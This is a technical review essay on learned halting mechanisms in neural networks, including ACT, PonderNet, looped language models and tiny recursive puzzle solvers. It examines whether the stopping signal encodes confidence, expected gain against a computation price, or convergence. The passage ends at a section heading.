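# Learned halting in neural networks: does the stopping signal express confidence or a price on computation?

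## What a halting signal is, and two accounts of what it means

Learned halting lets a neural network vary the amount of computation it uses for each input. An ordinary network passes every input through the same fixed series of layers, however hard the input is. A network with learned halting can repeat one block of layers, and a number it computes along the way determines when it stops and gives its answer. Researchers have built this mechanism into recurrent networks, language models, puzzle solvers and robot controllers. They have described the stopping number in two ways, as the network's confidence in its answer and as a mark of the point where more computation stops being worthwhile.

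Someone writing an important letter works in a similar way. She rereads and corrects the draft until at some point she posts it. We cannot tell why she stopped just from the fact that she posted it. She may think the letter is good, or she may think it is mediocre but doubt that another evening would improve it. She may also have stopped only because she changed nothing on the last reading.

### How a network repeats a step and stops

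A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called the state. If a block of layers outputs a state of the same size as the one it takes in, the network can feed each output back into the block as many times as its designers allow. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) describes a compact network of this kind for agents that choose actions. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a first state z₀. One small block F then refines the state up to eight times by the rule z_d = z_{d−1} + F(z_{d−1}), without new outside information. After each step, the same output layer computes the action the agent could take now. Another small layer, the halting head, uses the same state to compute the halting signal h_d, a number between 0 and 1. In evaluation, the agent acts at the first step where h_d exceeds 0.5, or at the eighth step if that never happens. The number of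 steps it has run by then is its exit depth on that input.

Halting heads are usually tiny. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced Adaptive Computation Time, a method on which many later designs build. Its head is a single unit that takes a weighted sum of the state and squashes it to between 0 and 1. Looped language models, which apply the same stack of layers several times before they predict a word or pick an option, often have such a head too, called an exit gate.

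In Salla and Stepputtis's design, the halting signal h_d is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of stopping at step d, given that the network has reached that step. During training, a random draw with this probability decides whether the network stops. With h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.5, the chance of stopping at exactly the second step is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. A signal of 0.5 therefore means that the network is as likely to stop as to continue, but nothing in the definition ties the signal to the chance that the action is a good one. Any such tie would have to come from training, and we would have to measure it to know whether it exists.

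### Two accounts of the signal

Confidence, in what follows, means an estimate of the probability that the current answer is correct. Many papers use a stand-in for it, the highest probability that the network assigns to any of the possible answers. Calibration is agreement between such estimates and what happens: of the cases that get 0.8, about 80% turn out correct. Expected gain is how much further computation should improve the answer, or, for an agent, the reward it collects. The price of computation is the weight that a training loss or a stopping rule puts on each extra step. (The loss is the number that training drives down.)

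According to the self-assessment account, the halting signal estimates the probability a that the current answer is correct, and the network stops once a is high enough. According to the cost trade-off account, the signal marks the point where the expected gain g from continuing falls below the price c of a step, whatever the value of a. Only the second account involves comparing the current answer with a later one that the network has not computed yet.

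Published descriptions of the halting signal favor different accounts. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026), a paper on small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, explicitly claims that the signal encodes confidence. The training method gives this claim some support, since the networks' halting heads learn from labels that mark each output as right or wrong. Graves adds a penalty for computation time to the loss and writes that the network has to learn to trade accuracy against speed. *LT2* (2026), a paper on a faster kind of looped model, describes the halting probability as the model's estimate of how likely it is that a position needs no further loops. That description fits either account, because an answer needs no more loops when it is right, but also when more loops would be useless.

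Weighing a computation's benefit against its cost is a much older idea than these networks. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Russell and Wefald then developed the theory now known as rational metareasoning, in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. The paper's rule is to stop when no computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same quantity to language models.

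### Four inputs that separate the accounts

An invented example shows where the two accounts differ. Each letter below stands for a large group of similar inputs, and the groups are equal in size. An accuracy of 0.50 means the network gets half of the group right. One rule stops when confidence reaches 0.85, and the other stops when the gain from one more step is below a price of 0.05. Both rules use perfect estimates.

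| Input | Accuracy now | After one more step | Gain | Confidence rule | Price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | stop | stop |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | continue | stop |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | continue | continue |
| D | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 | stop | continue |

The rules disagree only on group B, which is hopeless, and group D, which is good but improvable. Both run an extra step on two of the four groups, so the average exit depth alone cannot distinguish them. The confidence rule runs one of its two extra steps on B and ends with a mean accuracy of about 0.81, while the price rule runs that step on D instead and ends with 0.83.

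Case B is the more useful of the two. B and C start from the same confidence, so a signal that depends only on confidence must treat them alike, whatever its threshold. If a network reliably stops on B and continues on C, something besides confidence affects its signal. Similarly, A and B both have a gain of zero, so a network that stops on A and continues on B is not responding to gain alone. The disagreement on D, however, depends on the particular threshold and price. With a threshold of 0.90, the confidence rule would also continue on D, and with a price of 0.10, the price rule would also stop there. D is therefore informative only if the tester has some idea of the threshold and the price.

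B counts as hopeless only if no number of further steps would help. Suppose that B stayed at 0.50 after one extra step and rose to 0.90 after a second. The two steps would bring a gain of 0.40 for a total price of 0.10, but a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop before taking them. Hay and colleagues call such a rule myopic and note that it tends to stop too early, since changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the optimal rule computes further in any state where the myopic rule does, so the myopic rule can err only by stopping too early. According to Salla and Stepputtis, stopping at the first gain below the price is optimal if the gains never increase from one step to the next. To find out whether B is hopeless, a tester therefore has to run the network well past its stopping point.

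### Why longer computation on hard inputs settles nothing

Studies commonly find that networks with learned halting compute longer on hard inputs. Graves's network for predicting text one character at a time spent more steps on transitions that are hard to predict, such as the spaces between words and the ends of sentences. This pattern could mean that the network registers its own uncertainty, but the cost trade-off account predicts it too.

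Further computation can raise an answer's chance of being right by no more than the chance that it is wrong. An answer with a 0.95 chance of being right can improve by at most 0.05, so on easy inputs, where confidence is high, the possible gain is small and both rules stop. Hay and colleagues prove a more general limit. The expected number of computations under an optimal rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the price of one computation. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit for input D is 0.12 / 0.05, or 2.4 steps. On hard inputs that further steps would improve, such as C, both rules continue. A test set of inputs like A and C would therefore show a clean relation between difficulty and exit depth, but it could not show which account is true. Only low-confidence inputs that stay wrong despite further steps, or high-confidence inputs that would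 still improve, can distinguish the two accounts.

Results from looped language models show that such inputs are hard to find. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a looped model that picks among declared options and can run up to eight loops. It measured difficulty independently, by how many of three other models solved an item in a single pass. The exit gate, inherited from pre-training, stopped after an average of 4.2 loops on items that all three models solved, 4.7 on items that two solved, 4.9 on items that only one solved and 4.8 on items that none solved. It also stopped later on questions with the decisive evidence removed, after 5.0 loops compared with 4.5 on answerable ones.

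Extra loops improved the model's responses to unanswerable questions, even though no amount of looping can recover a missing sentence. The correct response to such a question in this study is to spread the probability evenly over the options, and the share that received an unwarranted firm answer fell from 27.1% after one loop to 17.5% after eight. These items are therefore closer to C than to B, and a gate that followed gain could also keep looping on them. That makes the last comparison weaker evidence for self-assessment than it first appears.

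Using more loops on harder tasks does not guarantee good performance. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that gates exited at later loops when the task required more operations. It compares these gates with forced exits, which make the network answer at a chosen loop regardless of its halting signal. The paper concludes that allocating depth by difficulty "is not sufficient on its own", because performance also depends on how good the answers are at each depth.

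### A signal that the answer has stopped changing

A third possibility is that the signal detects only convergence, meaning that the answer or the state has stopped changing. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) defines an exact label for this, in which an answer at a given loop counts as stable if it matches the answer at every later loop, whether or not it is correct. Because the label depends on later loops, a network deciding whether to stop can only predict it or use a proxy, such as how much its output changed in the last step.

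A settled answer is more likely to be right, but settled answers are wrong often enough to matter. In Gan and colleagues' model, 56.7% of answers never changed after the first loop, and 82.2% of those were correct, so more than one in six settled answers were wrong. Confidence also kept rising after answers had settled. From the first loop to the eighth, it rose by about the same amount on wrong answers (from 0.567 to 0.660) as on right ones (from 0.769 to 0.869).

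Convergence is harder to tell apart from a lack of expected gain. An answer that will never change again cannot improve, but answers can also keep changing without improving on average. In Gan and colleagues' model, further looping after the fourth loop corrected 4.0% of the answers and spoiled 3.6%, and after the fifth loop the two percentages were equal. A rule based on expected gain would stop there, while a rule based on convergence would continue because answers were still changing. Input B can be ambiguous in the same way, since its accuracy may stay at 0.50 because the answers are fixed or because they flip back and forth. If developers raise the price of computation and the network then stops earlier on the same inputs, convergence alone cannot explain the change, unless the new price also made the answers settle sooner.

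The literature often calls all of this "confidence". *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), which lets a language model skip its remaining layers, lists three "confidence measures": the gap between the two highest output probabilities, the similarity between the states of successive layers, and a small classifier that predicts whether an early exit would be consistent. The second measures convergence. Dillon also explains the confident halting signal by saying that the network detects its own convergence, as if converging were the same as being right.

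### The order of the checks

The first step in checking a claim about a particular network is to look at the loss that trained its halting head, because a head trained under a price on computation and a head trained on right-or-wrong labels warrant different presumptions. The second step is to check calibration, which requires only a set of inputs with known answers. If the signal estimates the probability of being correct, it should match the observed accuracy. Confidence and gain move together on easy inputs, so even a well-calibrated signal must then be tested on inputs like B and D, with forced exits to measure what further steps would have gained. The next step is to compare the signal with untrained readouts, which are stopping rules that need no halting head, such as a threshold on the highest probability or on the size of the last change. If a simple measure of change predicts the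 stops as well as anything else does, convergence remains a possible explanation. Planning agents, policies that refine an action and language models that reason in text come last because the moment of stopping also affects what these systems do or write next, which makes the same measurements harder to interpret.

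## Halting trained with a price on computation: Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) and PonderNet are the two standard ways of training a halting head to limit computation. Both add a penalty for long runs to the usual loss for wrong answers. Pagadala puts the exit gate of Ouro, a looped language model, in the same family. The ACT and PonderNet losses are simple enough that we can work out on paper which halting signals they favor. Both favor stopping when later steps would not reduce the loss by enough, whether the answer is already right or is wrong in a way that further steps cannot fix.

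### How ACT stops

Graves designed ACT for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per item, but with ACT it can make several updates, all with the same weights, before moving on. An extra input bit is 1 on the first update for an item and 0 afterwards, so the network can distinguish another update on the same item from a new item that happens to be identical.

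After update n, the network computes an output y_n and a halting signal h_n from its current state s_n. It stops at the first update, N, where the sum of the signals so far reaches 0.99. Each update before N gets a weight equal to its signal, and update N gets the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier weights. The network's output for the item is the weighted average of y_1 to y_N, and the state it carries forward is the average of s_1 to s_N with the same weights.

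Suppose the signals are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The third signal affects the result only by ending the run, so any value of 0.29 or more would have given the same weights. An ACT signal is thus a weight in an average, whereas the signal in Salla and Stepputtis's design is the probability of stopping at a step the network has reached.

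The ponder cost for an item is N + R, or 3.3 in this example. ACT sums the ponder cost over the sequence and adds it to the loss with weight τ, so τ is the price of computation. The ponder cost includes the remainder R because N is a whole number, and a tiny change in a signal usually leaves N unchanged, which provides no gradient. Raising the first or second signal by 0.01, however, lowers R by 0.01. If training keeps raising the early signals, their total eventually reaches 0.99 before the last update, and the run gets shorter.

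The ponder cost jumps when the number of updates, N, changes. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) plot this jump for a run whose second, third and fourth halting signals are all 1/3. When the first signal passes about 0.323, the run stops after three updates instead of four, and the ponder cost drops from about 4.01 to 3.34. Graves ignores these jumps by treating N as a constant when he computes gradients.

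### The gradient on the halting signal

Training nudges each signal in whichever direction lowers the total loss. For every update before the last, Graves derives this gradient:

∂(total loss)/∂h_n = (∂L/∂y)·(y_n − y_N) + (∂L/∂s)·(s_n − s_N) − τ

Here L is the prediction loss, and y and s are the averaged output and state. Raising h_n moves weight from the last update to update n. The first term is the change in L through the current output, and the second is the change in L through the state that later items inherit. The third term is the reduction in ponder cost. Training therefore raises h_n when moving the weight would increase L by less than τ, and lowers it when the increase would be greater.

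The cost trade-off account describes this same comparison, except that during training the later answer is already available. If update n and the last update have the same output and the same state, the first two terms are zero and the gradient is −τ. Training then raises h_n whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Unlike a loss with right-or-wrong labels, this expression does not reward a signal for matching the correctness of the answer.

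Correctness still affects the halting signal indirectly. Suppose the network gives a yes-or-no answer and is trained with cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If y is the output before the network converts it to a probability, the slope ∂L/∂y is equal in magnitude to the probability given to the wrong answer. When the network gives the right answer 0.98, the slope is 0.02, and multiplying it by an improvement of 0.2 in y between update n and the last update gives 0.004. When the network gives the right answer 0.50, the same improvement gives 0.1. With a computation penalty of 0.01, and ignoring the state, training would raise the signal in the confident case, where the product is smaller than the penalty, and lower it in the uncertain case, where the product is larger.

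An ACT signal can therefore rise with confidence on inputs where the output is still improving, so a correlation between the two would be unsurprising. But if the probability stays at 0.50 and y does not change, as with input B in the invented example, further steps bring no improvement, and training raises the signal even though confidence has not increased.

Another limitation is that the gradient compares update n only with the last update the network ran, so it contains no information about what update N + 1 would have achieved. Lowering the early signals can lengthen a run, but only as a side effect of giving more weight to the last output. An ACT network may therefore stop on an input without having been trained on whether the next few steps would have helped there.

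In a footnote, Graves reports that he also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each signal as the probability of stopping at that step. The networks learned to "cheat" by setting the first signal just below the halting threshold, keeping the following ones at zero and halting much later. With a first signal of 0.98, three zeros and then a 1, the network runs five updates, but the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. The fifth update gets a weight of just 0.02, and the networks compensated by producing much larger outputs and states there. The high first signal therefore did not express confidence in the first answer, which had little effect on the result.

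### Parity, logic, addition and sorting

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and trained 20 randomly initialized networks at each value of τ between 0.0001 and 1. He counted an example as wrong if the output sequence contained any mistake.

In the parity task, a network must determine whether a list contains an odd or an even number of ones. The network received all 64 entries at once. Between 1 and 64 of them were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. A small recurrent network with 128 units and no ACT got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, which had intermediate values of τ, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of entries to check.

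The networks with too high a price give clearer evidence. Their error rate rose sharply as the lists got harder, but they took about the same number of steps. A signal that estimated correctness would have to be badly miscalibrated to produce this pattern, whereas a high price on computation explains it directly.

In the logic task, each input held two bits and between one and ten logic gates to apply in turn, and the result carried over to the next input. Without ACT the lowest error was around 20%, and with a τ of 0.01 or less it was practically zero. At larger values of τ, the networks took one step per input and behaved like networks without ACT. The step count rose gradually with difficulty only from five gates to ten, and some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest case. Graves suspects that the networks had learned one method for short chains and another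 for long ones, in which case the step count reflects the method as well as how hard or doubtful the answer is.

In the addition task, the networks read up to five numbers of up to five digits each and gave the running total. ACT networks solved this perfectly at every time penalty tested. The number of steps grew about linearly with the number of digits, and at the highest penalties the networks used close to one step per digit.

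Sorting brought a smaller gain at a high cost. The networks read between 2 and 15 random numbers one at a time and then listed their positions in ascending order. ACT lowered the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without it. Most of the steps came in a burst near the end of the input. Since Graves asked for outputs only after the last number, the output term of the gradient is zero while the numbers are arriving, and only the effect on the state can shape the signal. At those positions there is no current answer whose correctness a halting signal could estimate. (A fifth experiment, on Wikipedia text, brought little gain in accuracy.)

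### What the price does to exit depth

Graves reports that the networks' behavior is quite sensitive to the time penalty τ and that a good value is not obvious. He adds that τ could be chosen in a principled way if time and error had a common unit, such as their cost in money. Without a common unit, the developer sets τ by trial and error, and the exit depth depends on the choice.

In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) measured this on parity and addition. They also trained networks that repeat every input a fixed number of times, to test whether ACT helps by choosing the number of steps or only by allowing more of them. The table gives the average number of steps per input, and "failed" means accuracy did not reach 98%.

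| Task | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.001 | Fewest fixed steps that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1.00 (failed) | 1.81 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 2 |
| Addition | 1.01 (failed) | 5.08 | 6.74 | 11.91 (failed) | 3 |

On addition, cutting the time penalty τ tenfold more than doubled the number of steps, and the network that ran longest was not accurate enough to pass. Its long runs are poor evidence that it detected its own errors, since runs at τ = 0.01 were shorter and gave better answers. Networks with a fixed number of steps per input did as well as ACT or better. With two fixed steps, a network solved parity after 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network needed 53,000. So ACT's gain over ordinary recurrent networks on these two tasks does not show that choosing the number of steps for each input is useful. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares ACT with three fixed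 steps and is more favorable to ACT, concluding that adaptive stopping may raise accuracy or match it with fewer steps.

These results do not rule out that the halting signal tracks convergence, because a separate network was trained for each value of the computation penalty τ, and networks trained with a higher penalty may settle on their answers sooner. Graves speculates that his parity networks processed larger chunks of the list per step when the penalty was higher. Separating the two explanations would require retraining only the halting head under different penalties, with the rest of the network fixed.

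The weight τ can fail to make stopping depth vary between inputs. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with 140 million parameters and at most eight loops at seven values of τ. At 0.0001 and 0.003, nearly every token (a word or piece of a word) ran all eight loops. At 0.1 and above, every token stopped after one loop under all but the strictest stopping threshold. Depth varied from token to token only at 0.01 and 0.03. They conclude that the weight "selects a depth, not a policy". The results for the four highest weights come from one training run each, so the exact values at which the behavior changes are uncertain. But if the weight makes every token stop at the same depth, we can't learn anything about a particular answer from where the model stopped.

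### PonderNet's loss

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) changed both the meaning of the halting signal and the loss. Its signal λ_n is a stopping probability of the same kind as Salla and Stepputtis's, so the chance of stopping at exactly step n is p_n = λ_n(1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_{n−1}). In use, the network halts with probability λ_n after each step and, if it halts, returns its current answer.

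ACT averages the outputs and computes one loss for the average. PonderNet computes a loss L_n for the answer at each step and averages the losses with the weights p_n. The results can differ greatly. If the target is 1 and two equally weighted steps output 0 and 2, ACT's average output is 1 and its squared error is 0. PonderNet's average loss is 1, because each output has a squared error of 1. Unlike ACT, PonderNet therefore trains the network to give a usable answer at every step where it might stop.

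Anyone testing a network with forced exits needs to know which kind of loss it was trained with. Wu and colleagues trained language models to predict from an average of the states from all loops, as ACT does, and then made them predict from the last state alone. The loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the 0.24 gap between their smallest and largest models. When they scored every loop separately in training, as PonderNet does, predicting from the last state alone did not raise the loss. A bad answer at a forced exit from an ACT-style network may therefore mean only that the answer was never scored by itself during training.

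The other part of PonderNet's loss is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the halting distribution and a prior. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The prior is geometric, meaning that it gives the same chance λ_p of stopping at every step, which makes the average run 1/λ_p steps long. It discourages runs much longer than that, and it also keeps some probability on every step, so that training tries out different depths. The total loss is:

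p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + … + p_NL_N + β·KL(p ‖ prior)

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on the 64-entry parity task, where it was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. In their tests, ACT solved the task at only a few values of τ, and its results varied widely between random seeds. Graves reported better results for ACT, but the two studies used different training settings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to ACT itself. PonderNet failed only when λ_p was 0.9, which gives a prior mean of about one step. When λ_p was 0.1, the prior mean was ten steps, but the trained networks used about three.

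In a harder version of the task, the networks trained on lists with 1 to 48 relevant entries out of 96 and were tested on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT was at chance. PonderNet took about five steps, almost twice as many as on the ordinary task. This result does not help us choose between the two accounts. These lists needed more steps and the extra steps worked, so they resemble input C, on which a confidence rule and a price rule would both continue.

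A transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of question-answering tasks about short stories, as an earlier transformer with ACT had done. The paper reports that it needed 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the ACT version. Average error was 0.15 with PonderNet and 0.29 with ACT, but the reported spreads of 0.9 and 1.4 are much larger than the difference, so the reduction in steps is the firmer result. None of these experiments compared the halting signal with the correctness of individual answers.

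### The best halting distribution

PonderNet's loss has a feature that makes it useful for the present question. If we treat the step losses L_1, L_2, … for an input as fixed numbers, we can solve for the halting distribution that minimizes the total. Write π_n for the prior probability of stopping at step n. The solution is:

p*_n = π_n·exp(−L_n/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_n·exp(−L_n/β) over all steps and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of p*_n, solve for L_n and substitute the result into the total loss. The total becomes β·KL(p ‖ p*) − β·log Z. The second term does not depend on p. The first is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best choice.

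If the answers at every step are worse by the same amount, the loss at each step rises by a constant c. Each term π_n·exp(−L_n/β) then shrinks by the factor exp(−c/β), and so does Z. The factor cancels, so the best distribution doesn't change.

The table shows this for three steps, a prior of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and β = 0.5. A cross-entropy loss of 0.1 means the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.90, and a loss of 0.7 means a probability of about 0.50.

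| Losses at steps 1, 2, 3 | Probability of the right answer | Best chances of stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 | Halting signal at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 throughout | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 throughout | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50, then 0.90 | 0.23, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50, then 0.90 | 0.32, 0.16, 0.53 | 0.32 |

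The best halting signal is the same in the first two rows, although the network is nearly sure of the right answer in the first and has only even odds of being right in the second. The 0.50 in the last column comes from the prior and would be 0.20 in both rows if the prior gave the first step 0.20. The second and third rows start with the same uncertain answer, but the signal falls to 0.23 only in the third, where a later step improves the answer. In the last row, all the improvement comes at the third step and none at the second, and the signal at step 1 is still below 0.50. The best signal therefore depends on all later steps, not just the next one as in the myopic rule.

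We can also work backward from the odds of stopping to the drop in loss. At any step, the odds of stopping under the best distribution are the prior odds divided by the prior-weighted average of exp(gain/β) over the later steps, where the gain is the drop in loss between the current step and the later one. In the third row, the prior odds at step 1 are 1 and the best odds are 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30. That gives a gain of 0.5 × log(1/0.30), or about 0.6, which matches the drop from 0.7 to 0.1.

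So someone who knows β and the prior can work out an expected gain from an ideal signal, but they can't recover the level of the loss from it. A signal below the prior's value means that further steps should help, and one above it means they should do harm. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.4 is also a gain of 0.6 and yields the same ideal signal, but it raises the probability of the right answer only from about 0.14 to 0.25.

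The penalty for each step comes from the prior. Under a geometric prior, log(1/π_n) grows by log(1/(1 − λ_p)) with every step, so the divergence term adds β·log(1/(1 − λ_p)) to the loss for each one. This is about 0.001 when λ_p = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the value Banino and colleagues used. The rest of the divergence term rewards spreading probability over several steps.

Figurnov and colleagues leave that reward out. They treat ACT as an improvised approximation to a model that maximizes the expected log-probability of the right answer minus τ times the expected number of steps. For fixed losses, the best policy is to stop with certainty at the step with the lowest L_n + τn. With τ = 0.05, this is step 1 for the first two rows of the table and step 2 for the third. Constants again make no difference, since they do not change which step is lowest. The best signals are all 0 or 1, so a signal close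 to 1 from such a network reflects a firm decision to stop and is not evidence that the network is confident in its answer. In image classifiers trained this way, the signals were close enough to 0 and 1 that a cutoff at 0.5 worked almost as well as sampling from them. The same cutoff lowered the accuracy of ACT-trained classifiers by at least 5%.

### Where the derivation departs from practice

The derivation assumes a halting head flexible enough to produce the best distribution for every input. A real head receives the network's state but not the losses, so it has to treat inputs with similar states alike and can at best respond to their average gain. If most uncertain states in the training data belong to inputs that more steps improve, the head will learn to continue on uncertain states in general, including those of inputs that more steps don't improve but that it cannot tell apart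 from the rest. Its signal would then follow confidence quite closely, although the loss does not reward it for doing so. When a network keeps running on inputs like B, this is therefore not evidence that its training rewarded self-assessment, because the head may just be unable to recognize B.

The derivation also holds the losses fixed, but in practice training changes the answers as well as the halting head. PonderNet weights the loss at each step by the probability of stopping there, so steps where the head is already likely to stop get most of the training and improve the most. Wu and colleagues traced a failure to this feedback. With β at 0.01, their models still ran more than six of the eight loops on average, even when each token stopped once its cumulative halting probability reached 5%. Raising β to 0.1 made the early loops good enough to use, and the average fell to about three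 loops at a threshold of 30%. At β = 1, nearly all tokens stopped at the same depth. The formula predicts this, because a large β makes exp(−L_n/β) almost equal for all steps and leaves only the prior.

PonderNet's own parity networks may show the same feedback. With λ_p at 0.1, they settled at about three steps. If the answers had been equally good from the third step up to the limit of 20, the best halting distribution for fixed losses would have followed the prior over those steps and averaged about nine. The later steps may have had too little training to give good answers, which would make stopping at three the best choice after the fact. In that case, the expected gain that the halting signal reflects depends partly on where the head happened to stop early in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports a related problem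 on binary addition, where a PonderNet-style head was sensitive to the order of the training data and often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time.

Losses stay fixed if the rest of the network is frozen while the halting head learns. *RecurTrace* (2026) added ACT and PonderNet penalties to a frozen looped model, along with a training signal that marked the best depth for each example. At all six penalty strengths, the model stopped after a single loop on average. The paper attributes this to the fact that few examples gained anything from more loops, so the pressure to stop outweighed the information about depth. It presents the collapse as a result of adding penalties to a finished model, not as evidence against either method when the whole network trains together. In that model, stopping after the first loop did not indicate whether the answer was right.

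## Halting heads trained to predict whether the answer is right: hierarchical and tiny recursive models

Some halting heads learn directly from labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. The best-known are those of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two small networks that solve Sudokus, mazes and other grid puzzles. Unlike the losses of ACT and PonderNet, theirs contain no penalty for extra steps. This initially favors the self-assessment account, because developers train the head to estimate correctness. We still need to find out how the head does this on new puzzles, and what its success implies about networks that never received such labels.

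### Two values in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that refines its state through two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. HRM computes in segments. After each segment it outputs a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, and passes its state to the next segment. Each answer is compared with the solution during training. A segment is one internal step in the sense used so far.

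After segment m, a single linear layer reads the state and computes two numbers between 0 and 1, a halt value H_m and a continue value C_m. They come from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much reward will follow from each available action. Halting earns a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 if any cell is wrong. Continuing earns nothing by itself. The training targets are:

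target for H_m = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

target for C_m = the larger of H_{m+1} and C_{m+1}

At the last permitted segment, the target for C_m is H_{m+1} alone. The network halts when H_m exceeds C_m or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. Some training runs also have a randomly chosen minimum length, so that the head learns how longer runs turn out.

The loss for both values is cross-entropy. Suppose the network is right in a fraction a of the cases that are indistinguishable from the head's input. An output h then has an average loss of −a·log h − (1 − a)·log(1 − h), which is lowest when h equals a. The ideal halt value H is therefore the probability that the current answer is correct, which is how we defined confidence. The ideal continue value C is the probability of ending with a correct answer if the network continues and stops at the best later point. The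 difference C − H is the expected gain from continuing. HRM therefore computes both quantities that have been proposed as the meaning of a halting signal, confidence and the expected gain from more computation.

The table applies this to the four groups in the invented example, assuming accuracy stays the same after the one extra step.

| Input | Ideal halt value | Ideal continue value | Expected gain |
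|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

The halt value separates A from B, which the ideal PonderNet signal cannot do. It does not separate B from C, but the difference between the halt and continue values does. The phrase "HRM's halting signal" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it refers to the halt value or the difference.

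Wang and colleagues write that minimizing the loss enables "nearly optimal stopping decisions". Since continuing carries no penalty, the best decision is the one most likely to end in a correct answer, however long it takes. If correct answers stay correct, another segment can't reduce that chance, so an ideal C would never fall below H and stopping early would have no advantage. Yet *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM used fewer than two segments on average while training on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus.

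The targets may explain why. When an answer is right and stays right, the target for H is exactly 1, but the target for C is one of the network's own later outputs, which is always a little below 1. H therefore tends to rise above C, and the network halts. When an answer is wrong and stays wrong, the target for H is 0 and the target for C is slightly above 0, so the network continues. In both cases continuing gains nothing, and the result of the comparison depends on whether the answer is right. This is deduced from the targets rather than measured, but it means that HRM's rule could act much like a confidence rule even though it formally compares the values of stopping and continuing.

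### How the Tiny Recursive Model drops the second value

TRM replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of 5 to 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau also removed the continue value, because computing its target required running the network for an extra segment at every training step. TRM's head outputs a single number q, the log-odds that the current answer is correct, and is trained with cross-entropy on the same right-or-wrong label. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes TRM as learning only a halting probability "of having reached the correct solution".

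TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, and a version with HRM's two-value head solved 86.1%, so removing the estimate of the gain from continuing did not reduce accuracy. But both versions used the head only during training and ran all 16 segments on the test puzzles, so the comparison does not show which halting rule works better at test time.

Training on a puzzle ends when q exceeds 0, which corresponds to a predicted probability above 0.5 that the answer is right. This is a confidence rule with a low threshold, and it ignores how much further computation would improve the answer.

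Any preference for speed comes from outside the head's loss. One source is the threshold, since the same head would produce longer runs at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. Another is the limit of 16 segments, which is the only thing that ends a run on a puzzle the network cannot solve. The training schedule also contributes, because a new puzzle starts when the network halts on the current one. The saved segments go to other puzzles, although the head gets no reward for saving them. The full prediction loss also applies to every segment's answer, which pushes the network to be right as early as it can.

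*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) keeps this arrangement. Its head predicts whether the answer is exactly right, and training on a puzzle ends when q passes 0, except that one time in ten the run must first reach a random minimum length. At test time the model again runs all 16 segments, so in models like this the halting signal never decides when a deployed network stops.

### What happens when the head decides

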